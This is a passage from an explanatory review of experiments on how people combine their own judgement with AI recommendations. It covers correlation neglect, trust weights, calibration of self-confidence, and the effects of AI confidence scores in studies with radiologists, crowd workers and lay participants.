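In the last row, the system does best alone because her double-counting hurts more than her private evidence helps. As overlap grows, the range of capabilities in which the two do best together narrows from both ends, until it disappears at complete overlap.

The second row also shows how undertrust can help. Halving the system's influence shrinks the double-counted evidence and recovers most of the loss, even though she remains unaware of the overlap. In the other two rows, the same discount lowers her accuracy. Kong and colleagues prove that, in their model, discounting a system at least as capable as the person never raises her accuracy. Undertrust therefore protects people only against weak systems whose recommendations mostly repeat what they already know.

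These losses are small. At a trust weight of 1, even complete overlap would leave this person at most 1.3 percentage points worse off than working alone. Double-counting matters more because it keeps people from gaining from a system than because it makes their judgement worse.

Amin and colleagues show that a system can improve without overlapping less with the person who uses it. If she holds 10 of the 50 cues in a field and the system picks up cues at random, she will on average already hold 20% of the system's cues, however many it picks up. On that assumption, a system that keeps improving while people keep neglecting overlap will eventually do better alone.

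The model makes several assumptions that don't hold in real decisions. It covers only yes-or-no questions, and it assumes that evidence follows a bell curve and that the person knows how capable they and the system are. It also assumes that the system conveys exactly how strong its evidence is, which a bare recommendation does not. The main results assume that both answers are equally common. When one answer is rarer, Kong and colleagues find that the range of conditions under which the person or the system does best alone becomes wider, if anything.

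### A test with language models

Kong and colleagues tested the model on ChatBench, a dataset from an online study in which 643 workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker had help from one of two 2024 language models, GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The analysis used the 2,199 cases, from 315 workers, in which a worker answered alone, stated their confidence, and then answered again after the language model had given a definite answer.

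The workers got 61.2% right alone and 82.4% with AI help. With GPT-4o they reached 85.1%, below the 88.4% GPT-4o got alone. With Llama they reached 79.5%, statistically indistinguishable from the 78.7% Llama got alone.

Kong and colleagues estimated a trust weight of 0.285, so the workers gave the system little more than a quarter of the weight it deserved. This did only modest harm, because many of the recommendations were very strong. On most questions a language model was either always right or always wrong in about 50 attempts, which Kong and colleagues treated as a probability of 99.5% or 0.5%. A probability of 99.5% is 5.3 in log-odds, which falls to 1.5 when multiplied by 0.285. Workers who called themselves very confident were right 78.7% of the time, which is only 1.3 in log-odds, so even they should often have ended up switching.

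Kong and colleagues simulated a decision rule to see how far better trust would raise accuracy when worker and system disagreed. The rule chose the answer more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the language model's success rate on that question. It followed GPT-4o in about 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real workers, and raised accuracy by 2.6 points to 87.7%. With Llama, it lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The workers could read Llama's reasoning and sometimes see that it was wrong, whereas the rule used only those two numbers.

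The estimate of a quarter probably overstates how unreasonable the workers were. The rational benchmark used each language model's success rate over repeated attempts at the same question, which the workers couldn't know from the single conversation they saw. Kong and colleagues also inferred the weight from whether final answers were right, because the workers never stated a probability after getting help.

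ChatBench provides even less evidence about overlap. One method gave estimates of 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, while another gave 0.48 and 0.37, which reverses the order. Estimates of awareness ranged from 0.3 to 1, depending on the method, so Kong and colleagues could rule out complete neglect but little more. The method they prefer gave an overlap of about 0.20 in mathematics and almost none in moral reasoning, which fits the idea that people and language models learn the same procedures for solving equations. With overlap this low, the harm that the model predicts from double-counting would be hard to detect in these data.

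### Radiologists and shared evidence

An experiment with professionals provides stronger evidence of correlation neglect. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. For each patient, the radiologists gave the probability of various findings and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. They always saw the X-ray, but the researchers varied whether they also saw the AI system's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The system had learned from about 224,000 X-rays but had no access to clinical histories, so radiologists who saw the history had information the system lacked.

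The experiment ran in three versions. In the largest, 159 radiologists read different patients under each of the four conditions. In another, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without the system and then with it. The last two versions show how the same radiologist's belief about the same patient changed.

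Many of the findings have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. This standard could be wrong, but the main results held when they constructed it in several other ways.

When shown one patient with a finding and one without, the system gave the higher probability to the one who had it 85% of the time. By this measure it outperformed 78% of the radiologists. Optimally combining its predictions with the radiologists' would have raised the figure to 88%, so the radiologists' predictions contained useful information that the system's lacked.

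Seeing the system's predictions reduced the gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the system's by 18.3%. On average, though, it brought the radiologists no closer to the specialists' opinion, whereas seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4.0%. The system's predictions made the radiologists more accurate when those predictions were confident that a finding was absent, and less accurate when they were uncertain. They also made the radiologists less accurate when the radiologists had themselves been confident that a finding was absent.

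Agarwal and colleagues compared several models of how the radiologists changed their minds. The best fit was:

new log-odds = 0.26 × system's evidence + 0.88 × radiologist's own log-odds

The system's evidence here is the difference in log-odds between its prediction and the base rate. Suppose a finding occurs in 10% of patients, a radiologist puts its probability at 5%, and the system puts it at 40%. Under the formula, her probability rises to about 11%, much less than the 24% she would reach by following the simple rule and adding the system's evidence in full.

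Underweighting alone cannot explain the harm, however. Someone who gives good evidence too little weight moves too little in the right direction, which is still better than not moving. To end up worse off, the radiologists must sometimes have moved too far or in the wrong direction, and neglecting shared evidence can cause both. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow that usually leads the system to predict 70%, but this time it predicts 40%. She should become less worried, because the prediction is lower than the shadow would lead her to expect. If she treats the prediction as independent of what she saw, she becomes more worried instead, because 40% is well above the base rate.

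The researchers estimated that neglect would lead radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings. In those readings, seeing the system's prediction increased their average error by 4.2 percentage points. In another 25.1%, neglect would lead them in the right direction without making them overshoot, and their average error fell by 9.5 points. In the remaining 52.4%, where overshooting was possible, it rose by 3.2 points. These gains and losses almost cancel, which explains why the predictions gave no benefit on average.

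Because the radiologists combined the two sources so poorly, it was usually best to let either the system or an unaided radiologist decide each case. Agarwal and colleagues found that few cases were best decided by a radiologist with access to the system, but that many would be if radiologists could learn to combine the evidence correctly.

The formula describes an average radiologist, but individuals varied widely. About 48% improved with the system, and a reanalysis by Daniel Martin found larger gains among radiologists with better-calibrated beliefs about their own accuracy. The researchers had not registered their comparison of models in advance, and the radiologists had no chance to learn from feedback.

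If Kong and colleagues' model applies here, giving the system more weight would help most of these radiologists on average, even if they kept neglecting the overlap, because the system was more capable than they were. Kong and colleagues name this experiment as one that researchers could use to estimate the model's quantities, but they did not make those estimates themselves.

### When the recommendation carries no probability

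The radiologists saw a probability for each finding, but many systems give only a label, such as "high risk". Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, studied how people respond to such labels. DGP stands for "data-generating process", here the unknown way the system arrives at its recommendations. In the study, 377 American adults each saw 160 photographs and estimated the probability that the person pictured was over 21. They then saw a recommendation from an "AI Assistant", either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answer.

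The system was right 76.3% of the time. A participant's belief counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 50%. By that measure, participants were right 61.8% of the time before the recommendation and 66.2% after it. The system was more accurate than 98.4% of participants working alone, so nearly all of them would have done better by accepting every recommendation. But participants left their belief unchanged in 78.6% of cases.

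Participants hardly changed their beliefs when the recommendation confirmed a strong belief, but changed them a lot when it contradicted one. The table compares their average beliefs with the simple log-odds rule. The system recommended "Over 21" for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were under, so that recommendation multiplies the odds that someone is over 21 by 2.75. An "Under 21" recommendation multiplies the odds that someone is under 21 by 4. The two middle rows use the midpoints of the ranges that Kovach and colleagues report.

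| First belief that the person is over 21 | Recommendation | Average belief afterwards | Log-odds rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 | 31.8% | 7% |
| About 45% | Over 21 | About 53% | 69% |
| About 55% | Under 21 | About 47% | 23% |
| 97.6% | Under 21 | 77.6% | 91% |

Under the log-odds rule, a recommendation should move people most when they are unsure and least when they are nearly certain, but participants did the opposite. A formula with constant weights on the two sources, like the one that fitted the radiologists, cannot reproduce this pattern. Kovach and colleagues got a better fit from a rule that two of them had helped devise. Under this rule, people who already lean towards the recommended answer stay where they are. The others move part of the way to 50%, treating the recommendation as a reason to doubt themselves but not as evidence of any particular strength.

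Telling people how accurate the system was barely changed how they revised their beliefs. Half of the participants learned its overall accuracy and were reminded, with every recommendation, how often it was right for people over and under 21. The other half were told nothing about its accuracy.

Even these figures were not enough to work out the correct weight, because the participant and the system may rely on the same features. A participant looking at a man with a full beard needs to know how often the system recommends "Over 21" for bearded men who are over 21, and how often for those who are under. If a beard affects the system's recommendation as much as it affects her own judgement, the recommendation adds little to what she has already seen. To calculate what a rational person would believe, Kovach and colleagues had to assume that the participant's and the system's judgements were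 independent, and the last column of the table rests on the same assumption.

The rule also assumes that people's first beliefs were well calibrated. More of those beliefs fell between 96% and 100% than in any other range of the same width, but participants were right only 61.8% of the time overall. If many of the people who claimed near-certainty were badly overconfident, they had good reason to revise their beliefs more than the rule implies when the system contradicted them.

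## Confidence in one's own judgement

An overconfident person rejects recommendations that are more likely to be right than she is, and an underconfident person accepts recommendations that are less likely to be right. The harm from either error depends on the system's accuracy.

Suppose a radiologist is right on 70% of scans of a certain kind and is equally confident about all of them. She knows how accurate an AI system is on these scans but may misjudge her own accuracy. When she and the system disagree, she follows whichever she believes is more accurate, so her final accuracy is either the system's or her own 70%.

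| System's accuracy | She believes she is right 55% of the time | She believes 70% (correct) | She believes 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 60% | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Underconfidence lowers her accuracy by 10 points with the 60% system, and overconfidence lowers it by 10 points with the 80% system. Each has no effect with the other three systems. She loses accuracy only when the system's accuracy lies between her real accuracy and her estimate of it.

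### Who gains most from a system's help

Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, measured how much people's knowledge of their own ability affects what they gain from an AI system. Their 732 participants each saw 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that the person pictured was over 21, the same task Kovach and colleagues used. Half of the people pictured were over 21, and participants never learned whether they had been right. The researchers randomly chose 493 participants to see an AI system's probability for half of the photographs, while the other 239 worked alone. The first group knew that the system's probabilities were calibrated, and that the system was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best.

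The photographs that everyone judged alone gave two scores for each participant:

ability = share of photographs where the stated probability falls on the correct side of 50%

calibration = −|average confidence − ability|

Confidence here means the probability a participant gives to the answer she leans towards, so a participant who puts the chance of "over 21" at 30% is 70% confident that the person in the photograph is younger. If a participant's confidence averages 75% and she is right on 65% of the photographs, her calibration is −10 points. A participant whose average confidence is 10 points below her accuracy also scores −10, and a perfect score is zero.

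When participants worked alone, they were right 65.5% of the time, and their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 10.6 points on average. About 80% were overconfident. Seeing the system's probabilities raised their accuracy by 6.9 points. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 1.4 points more, or about 20%. Each additional standard deviation of ability reduced the gain by 2.2 points, since skilled participants had less room to improve. The table shows the estimated gains for people one standard deviation above or below average in calibration and ability.

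| | Well calibrated | Poorly calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 9.7 points | 7.0 points |
| High ability | 5.4 points | 2.7 points |

People who were weak at the task and knew it gained the most. More confident participants did worse mainly on photographs where the system was right, and less confident participants did worse mainly on those where it was wrong. This is consistent with overconfident people rejecting too many recommendations and underconfident people accepting too many.

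Among participants with equal ability scores who never saw the system, good calibration did not predict accuracy. It should have done so if it were only a sign of skill that the score missed.

The calibration score is crude because it compares only average confidence with average accuracy. A participant could be right on 80% of the answers she holds with 60% confidence and on 70% of those she holds with 90% confidence. If she gave equal numbers of each, her confidence and accuracy would both average 75%, and she would get a perfect score despite being right more often when she felt less sure. Caplin and colleagues found similar results with another measure of calibration. But most participants were overconfident, so the main score largely reflects how little people overrated themselves.

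The system was also more accurate than about 94% of people working alone, and 68% of those who saw its probabilities would have done better by copying its answer every time. Under these conditions, almost anything that makes people less sure of themselves is likely to help. Overconfidence would have done them much less harm if the system had been less accurate than they were.

The system also narrowed the gap in scores between participants at the 75th and 25th percentiles, from 5.84 points to 3.86, a reduction of 34%. Caplin and colleagues calculated that if everyone were perfectly calibrated, the gap would hardly change without the system, at 5.80 points, but would fall to 2.30 with it, a reduction of 61%. The system would narrow the gap more in that case because weaker participants also tended to judge themselves less accurately, which limited their gains. The version that *Management Science*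 published in 2026, *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

This calculation assumes that if a poorly calibrated person learned to judge herself better, she would gain as much from the system as people who are already well calibrated. The researchers could randomly assign the system's help but not people's calibration, so the experiment does not test that assumption.

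### The same pattern among radiologists

Martin, who co-wrote that paper, has since looked for the pattern in professionals. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) calculates the same two scores for all 227 radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' X-ray experiment. A reading counted as correct if the radiologist's probability fell on the same side of 50% as the average opinion of the five specialists.

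A radiologist who happens to read one X-ray badly without the system will seem less able and will also seem to gain more from its help. To avoid this, Martin calculated each radiologist's ability and calibration separately for every patient, using only readings of the other patients' X-rays.

The radiologists were right on 90.1% of readings without the system and 90.6% with it, a mean gain of 0.52 percentage points. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, each standard deviation of better calibration was associated with a gain 0.49 points larger. On these estimates, a radiologist of average accuracy gained about one point if her calibration was one standard deviation above average, and almost nothing if it was one standard deviation below.

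This association does not show that improving a radiologist's calibration would make the system more useful to her. It also appears only when the analysis accounts for accuracy. Better-calibrated radiologists tended to be more accurate, and more accurate radiologists gained less from the system. This offset the association, so calibration on its own had no relation to improvement.

The result also depends on how Martin measured calibration and which radiologists the analysis included. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The table shows the main result and several alternatives.

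| Analysis | Radiologists | Change in improvement per standard deviation (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 227 | +0.49 | 0.026 |
| Every radiologist given equal weight | 227 | +0.50 | 0.054 |
| Overconfidence instead of calibration | 227 | −0.34 | 0.121 |
| Calibration checked in ten separate bands | 227 | +0.36 | 0.238 |
| Only readings without clinical history | 227 | +0.64 | 0.063 |
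| Only readings with clinical history | 227 | +0.26 | 0.239 |
| Only radiologists who read different patients with and without the system | 159 | +0.48 | 0.174 |
| Only radiologists who read the same patients weeks apart | 33 | +0.15 | 0.302 |
| Only radiologists who read each patient alone, then again with the system | 35 | +0.81 | 0.009 |
| A subsample based on an earlier study | 140 | +0.34 | 0.246 |

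The result stayed significant when Martin combined the specialists' opinions differently or replaced them with those of other radiologists in the experiment. All the estimates are in the same direction, and those from small groups are inevitably imprecise. But the association was weakest among the 33 radiologists who read the same patients with and without the system in separate sessions, which is the closest comparison. It was strongest among the 35 who saw the system's predictions on a second reading, where some of the improvement may have come from looking at the X-ray again. Martin did not preregister the analysis. The radiologists' data are therefore consistent with the experiment on faces but provide much weaker evidence.

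### Teaching people how good they are

If poor calibration keeps people from using an AI system well, training them to judge their own accuracy better might help. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested this in three studies. Participants read profiles listing a person's age, education, occupation and similar details, and judged whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI system was right on 15 of the 20 main cases.

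In the first study, which involved no training, 94 participants gave an answer and their confidence in it, saw the system's recommendation and then made a final decision. The researchers measured miscalibration by sorting each participant's answers into bands of similar confidence, finding the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaging the gaps. With this measure, called expected calibration error, overconfidence in one band does not cancel underconfidence in another.

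Participants with larger errors showed both more underreliance (a correlation of 0.40) and more overreliance (0.34). However, Ma and colleagues used the older scoring, which ignores people's first answers, so people who are bad at the task will score high on both. They will also tend to be overconfident, so lack of skill could account for part of these correlations.

When participants disagreed with the system, they made more errors if they had been confident in a wrong answer or unsure of a right one. This fits the idea that people keep the answers they feel sure of and give up the others.

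In the second study, 241 people made the same kind of judgement without the system, and the researchers compared three ways of improving their calibration. Before stating their confidence, one group had to name features of the profile that pointed to the opposite answer and give the most likely reason they might be wrong. Another group could bet up to 10 coins, worth about five cents, on each answer. A third group first practised on 20 extra profiles, learning after each one the right answer and whether they had been overconfident or underconfident, and then saw a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy. A control group did none of these.

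All three trained groups were more accurate than the control group, but only considering the opposite and receiving feedback improved calibration. Participants found considering the opposite more complex and mentally demanding than the other methods. The control group was the worst calibrated, yet it rated its own confidence as more appropriate than either of the better-calibrated groups did. People who need this training may therefore be unlikely to ask for it.

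One weakness of the feedback method is that it labels a person overconfident whenever she is confident and wrong, and underconfident whenever she is unsure and right. Even a perfectly calibrated person will be wrong on one in five of the answers she gives with 80% confidence. If she takes each label as a correction, she may adjust confidence that was already accurate.

In the third study, Ma and colleagues brought back the system and gave feedback training to 57 of 117 participants. The trained participants were better calibrated, and when they disagreed with the system, they more often followed whichever was more confident, themselves or the system. Their final decisions were more accurate than those of the untrained participants or the system. They also showed less underreliance but no less overreliance.

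Most of this benefit may have come from better judgement rather than better reliance. Trained participants were right on 78% of cases before they saw a recommendation, compared with 75% for the system, and seeing the recommendation did not significantly improve their accuracy. In cases where they had first disagreed with the system, they were not significantly more accurate than untrained participants. Under the older scoring, people who get more answers right at the start will show less underreliance even if they never change an answer. The trained participants had also practised on 20 more profiles with the correct answers, so the study cannot separate the effect of better calibration from that of practice.

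Ma and colleagues also describe an experiment by Gaole He and colleagues (2023) on people who overrate their own ability, a tendency known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. Such people often dismiss a system's recommendations, and the experiment used a tutorial to correct their view of their ability. The tutorial addressed how well they thought they did on the task overall, so it could give them a reason to accept more recommendations but could not show them which ones to accept.

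Feedback looked less promising in *Beyond Awareness* (Cau and Spano, 2025). In the first study, 128 people judged incomes in the same way and received feedback after each answer. Cau and Spano counted people as well calibrated if their average confidence was within 5 points of their accuracy. By that standard, 90.6% were overconfident, 8.6% were well calibrated, and one person was underconfident.

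In their second study, 159 people received this feedback on 20 profiles, followed by a summary of how well calibrated they had been. They then judged 20 new profiles. Among the 53 who worked alone, accuracy went from 62.3% to 60.4%. The feedback did not correct their overconfidence, as 42 of them had been overconfident during the training and 44 were overconfident afterwards.

This conflicts with the improvement that Ma and colleagues found, but they compared trained people with untrained ones, while Cau and Spano compared people's answers after the training with their answers during it. Any benefit that appeared within the first few practice cases would be hard to see in Cau and Spano's comparison.

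Another third of the participants in Cau and Spano's study answered alone and then saw the system's recommendation and its confidence. Their accuracy rose from 62.9% to 70.3%, and their calibration also improved. But the 49 who had been overconfident in training ended up agreeing with the system on 88% of profiles. Their final answer was wrong in 86% of the cases where the system was wrong and in 11% of those where it was right. The system was right on 75% of the profiles, so they would have been more accurate if they had always followed it.

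The participants' calibration error fell by almost half between their first answer and their final one, after they had seen how confident the system was. This is weak evidence that they became better at judging their own accuracy, because a person who copies both the answers and the confidence of a calibrated system will look well calibrated however little she knows about it.

The last third of participants received help that depended on how they had done in training. Most of them were overconfident and more confident than the system. These participants saw the recommendation immediately when the system was confident, but otherwise had to answer first. This group reached 67.1%, better than working alone but no better than receiving the recommendation after every first answer.

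Cau and Spano also gave participants a questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking, the tendency to consider evidence that goes against one's favoured belief. High scorers were more accurate and rejected fewer correct recommendations, but there were signs that they also accepted more wrong ones. Because the system was much better than its users, a general willingness to accept its recommendations would be enough to raise accuracy.

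### Raising or lowering confidence on purpose

Another proposal is to raise or lower a person's confidence in particular cases, whether or not it then matches her accuracy. Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) estimated what this could achieve in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They asked 121 people to read short summaries of companies' earnings calls and predict whether each company's share price would rise or fall over three days. Participants then saw an AI system's prediction, with a stated accuracy of either 51% or 80%, and made a final decision.

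When participants disagreed with the system, they accepted its prediction 42.3% of the time if their confidence was low and 23.2% if it was high. Confidence mattered more than the system's stated accuracy. Unsure participants accepted 39.8% of predictions from a system they believed was barely better than chance, while confident ones accepted only 29.8% from a system they believed was 80% accurate.

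Takayanagi and colleagues compared acceptance rates and concluded that shaping confidence could improve the joint performance of person and system by nearly 50%. The table shows how often participants accepted the system's prediction when they disagreed with it.

| | Low confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 41.2% | 27.9% |
| System wrong | 43.2% | 20.9% |

When the system was right, unsure participants accepted its prediction 47.6% more often than confident ones, in relative terms. When it was wrong, confident participants accepted its prediction 51.6% less often than unsure ones. The researchers did not manipulate confidence, so these differences may have other causes. Confident participants may have had better reasons for their answers, or may be people who seldom change their minds.

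To gain both benefits, a designer would have to make people less confident when the system is right and more confident when it is wrong. A designer who could tell these cases apart could correct the system instead. If the differences in the table were entirely due to confidence, lowering confidence in every case would add about 13 correct decisions per 100 disagreements where the system was right, and about 22 errors per 100 where it was wrong. This would help only if the system was right in more than 63% of disagreements.

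To explore how such shaping might work in practice, the researchers also used simple statistical models to predict whether a participant's confidence would be high or low. The models were 67% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. Participants were more confident after reading a summary with positive or negative wording than after a neutral one with the same facts, though the strength of the wording was only weakly correlated with confidence (0.22). Stronger wording gives an investor no new information about the share price, so any confidence it adds is likely to make her calibration worse unless she was underconfident.

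### How a system changes people's confidence

In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that working with an AI system can weaken the link between people's confidence and their accuracy. Their 270 participants judged incomes in three stages of 40 profiles each: first alone, then with one that showed its confidence, then alone again. In the second stage, the system was right 80% of the time and its confidence averaged 80.4%. Participants always gave their own answer and confidence before they saw the system's.

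People's confidence in their own answers moved towards the system's average confidence, falling for some who had been more confident than the system and rising for some who had been less confident. It made no detectable difference whether participants made the final decision themselves, left it to whichever was more confident, the participant or the system, or just watched the system decide.

In the third stage, after the system was removed, participants' confidence was still closer to the system's than in the first stage, though less close than in the second. Feedback weakened this shift. Among participants who were told after each profile whether they were right, confidence in the third stage was no longer significantly closer to the system's than in the first. Among those who got no feedback, the shift persisted and did not weaken significantly.

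Participants' accuracy stayed at about 64% throughout, so their confidence did not change because they became more skilled. But every participant saw the system's confidence at some point, and no group worked through all three stages without the system. The experiment therefore cannot rule out that practice alone would have changed participants' confidence in the same direction.

The shift made most participants' calibration worse. In the second stage, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but still less confident than the system, so moving towards its 80% took their confidence further from their accuracy. Suppose one of them is right 64% of the time, feels 72% sure, and goes with whichever side is more confident. When the system disagrees with 75% confidence, she will follow it. If her confidence later rises to 78%, she will reject the same recommendation, although she is no better at the task.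 So a system that shows well-calibrated confidence can lead people to reject its correct recommendations.

The results fit this example. Before working with the system, more accurate participants tended to be slightly more confident, but afterwards there was no detectable relation. Among participants who made the final decision themselves, those with worse calibration rejected more correct recommendations, accepted fewer wrong ones and were less accurate overall. Li and colleagues measured how each person's average confidence shifted, but they do not report whether people also became worse at telling their own right answers from their wrong ones, which matters more for choosing which recommendations to follow.

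Seeing a system's output can also raise people's confidence in tasks with no single right answer. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or an office retreat. In the first of two experiments, 200 participants could ask for a plan written by GPT-4. They were more likely to ask when they had more confidence in the AI and less in themselves. Those who asked became more confident in the AI, while those who declined became more confident in themselves.

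These changes might only reflect the kind of people who ask for help, so in the second experiment Colombatto and colleagues randomly chose which of 300 participants would receive the AI's plan. Receiving it made people more confident in both the AI and themselves. People's confidence in themselves after such a task partly reflects their confidence in the AI's plan, so it is a poor guide to how well they would do alone or how carefully they should check the next plan.

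The researchers had removed an important step from every plan the AI produced. Participants who chose to use the AI wrote more detailed plans but often failed to notice the missing step.

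## Beliefs about the system's reliability

A person who judges her own accuracy well still has to judge how likely the system is to be right. Suppose a radiologist reads 75% of scans correctly and an AI system reads 80%. If she knows only these averages, she does best by following the system every time, which gets 80% right. But suppose half the scans are sharp and half are blurred. The system is right on 95% of the sharp ones and 65% of the blurred ones, while she is right on 75% of both. If she follows the system on sharp scans and her own reading on blurred ones, she gets 85% right.

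Few users know which cases a system is likely to get wrong, so designers often attach a confidence score to each recommendation. The score is useful only if it is higher when the system is more likely to be right, and calibration alone does not ensure this.

### Confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied how well a system's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, which they call metacognitive sensitivity. They found that this sensitivity can matter more than accuracy.

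Suppose a person answers four-option questions and is right 55% of the time. One system is right on 66 questions out of 100 and has the same confidence in every answer. She does best by always following it, which gets 66 right. A second system is right on 55, but its confidence is high on those 55 and low on the other 45. She can follow it when its confidence is high and answer the other 45 herself. If she is right on 55% of those, she gets about 25 more, or about 80 in total.

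Her advantage depends on how well she does on the questions the system gets wrong. If those questions are hard for everyone and she answers only 20% of them correctly, she gets 9 more right instead of 25. Her total is then 64, and the more accurate system would have helped her more.

Li and Steyvers worked out the general case for a person who is equally sure of every answer. She should follow the system whenever its score is above a switch point, the score at which the system is exactly as likely to be right as she is:

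combined accuracy = share of cases below the switch point × her accuracy + share of cases above it × the system's accuracy on those cases

They then ran an experiment in which 110 people watched coloured dots move for three seconds and judged which of four colours was the most common. Participants gave their answer and confidence, saw a simulated system's answer and confidence, and could then revise. They learned the right answer after each of the 100 trials. Each participant worked with one of five systems.

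Sensitivity in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% means confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. The last column applies the researchers' formula to someone who is 55% sure of every answer.

| System's accuracy | System's sensitivity | People before advice | People after advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
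| 66% | 50% | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 76% | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 89% | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 99% | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 99% | 57% | 78% | 77% |

People who worked with the 55% system were 11 points more accurate than those who worked with a 66% system whose confidence was useless. They also did far better than they or their system did alone. Each group had only 21 to 23 members, but the 55% system's advantage over the three less sensitive systems was statistically significant.

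The task favoured the less accurate system. Every animation had the same numbers of dots and the researchers simulated the systems, so there was little reason to expect the systems' mistakes to fall on the trials that people found hardest. In radiology, by contrast, the system and the person may well both miss a faint tumour. Sensitivity also makes no difference to someone who can only guess, because she should follow the system whatever its confidence.

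Sensitivity is harder to improve than calibration. If a system's answers with 90% confidence are right only 70% of the time, its designers can have it display 70% instead. This relabelling keeps the scores in the same order, so it cannot make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But designers may rarely have to give up accuracy to get sensitivity. When Li and Steyvers compared 102 variants of older open language models on a reading test, the more accurate ones usually had higher sensitivity too (a correlation of 0.84).

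### When the confidence is misleading

People tend to follow confident recommendations whether or not the confidence is justified. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, then saw a recommendation with high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the recommendations so that 10 of the 20 were right. In a pilot study, people working alone solved about 26% of the puzzles.

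On eight puzzles, the confidence was high when the recommendation was right and low when it was wrong. On seven it was the reverse, and on the other five it was medium. Seeing the recommendation raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points on the first eight puzzles and by 2 points on the seven with reversed confidence.

Most of the damage came from participants ignoring correct recommendations. When their first answer was wrong and the system recommended the right one with low confidence, the odds of staying wrong were about six times the odds of switching to the right answer. When the system's confidence was high, they were about half the odds of switching. Participants were less likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. The odds of giving up a right answer were 0.46 times the odds of keeping it when the system recommended a wrong answer with high confidence, and 0.14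 times when its confidence was low.

A single recommendation can't be calibrated or miscalibrated, though Fregosi and colleagues use those terms for their two kinds of confidence. A calibrated system is right on 30% of the answers it gives with 30% confidence, and this experiment would count every one of those right answers as miscalibrated. The experiment therefore tested something closer to discrimination. All participants also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so the puzzles may explain some of the difference between 20 points and 2.

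Participants rated recommendations as slightly more useful when the confidence was appropriate (2.21 on a four-point scale) than when it was not (2.09). Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants partly sensed when the confidence was wrong, but they may instead have found a recommendation more useful when it helped them solve the puzzle. The level of confidence made a bigger difference to the ratings, which were 2.48 when confidence was high and 1.87 when it was low.

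An earlier study asked people directly whether a system's confidence was accurate. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had 126 people identify cities from photographs with a system that was right 70% of the time. Its average confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third. Of the participants with the underconfident system, 29% recognised that its confidence was too low, and of those with the overconfident one, 26% recognised that it was too high. Random guessing among the three possible answers would have done slightly better. Most thought the confidence was about right.

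| System's average confidence | Recommendations adopted | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.5% | 6.5 |
| 70% | 57.0% | 11.9 |
| 80% | 69.6% | 7.2 |

A gap of this size is hard to detect even with feedback. If a system gives 20 recommendations, each with 80% confidence, a user should expect 16 to be right. If only 14 are, the shortfall could easily be due to chance.

In a second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people whether their system was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback after each practice photograph and a summary at the end. About three quarters of the participants with a miscalibrated system now recognised the problem, but their final decisions did not improve significantly. Those with the overconfident system accepted fewer wrong recommendations but rejected more correct ones. They had lost trust in the system's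 answers as well as its confidence scores, although it was still right 70% of the time. They seem to have taken the warning as a sign that the system was bad at the task, when they should only have adjusted its confidence scores downwards.

### Learning to read a system's confidence

People may judge better when to follow a system if they can learn from experience how well its confidence predicts its accuracy. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this with 200 people, who each completed 50 trials. Participants watched moving dots for one second, then saw which colour a simulated system had judged more common and how confident it was. After judging whether the system was correct, they immediately learned the answer.

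The animation was a cover story: the colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning how the system's confidence related to its accuracy. The system was correct half of the time, but an ideal observer using its confidence would have judged 97% of trials correctly. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four patterns of confidence.

| Pattern | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
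|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

By the end, participants with the overconfident and underconfident systems judged as accurately as those with the standard one. Participants with the overconfident system accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first, but only 19% in the last ten trials.

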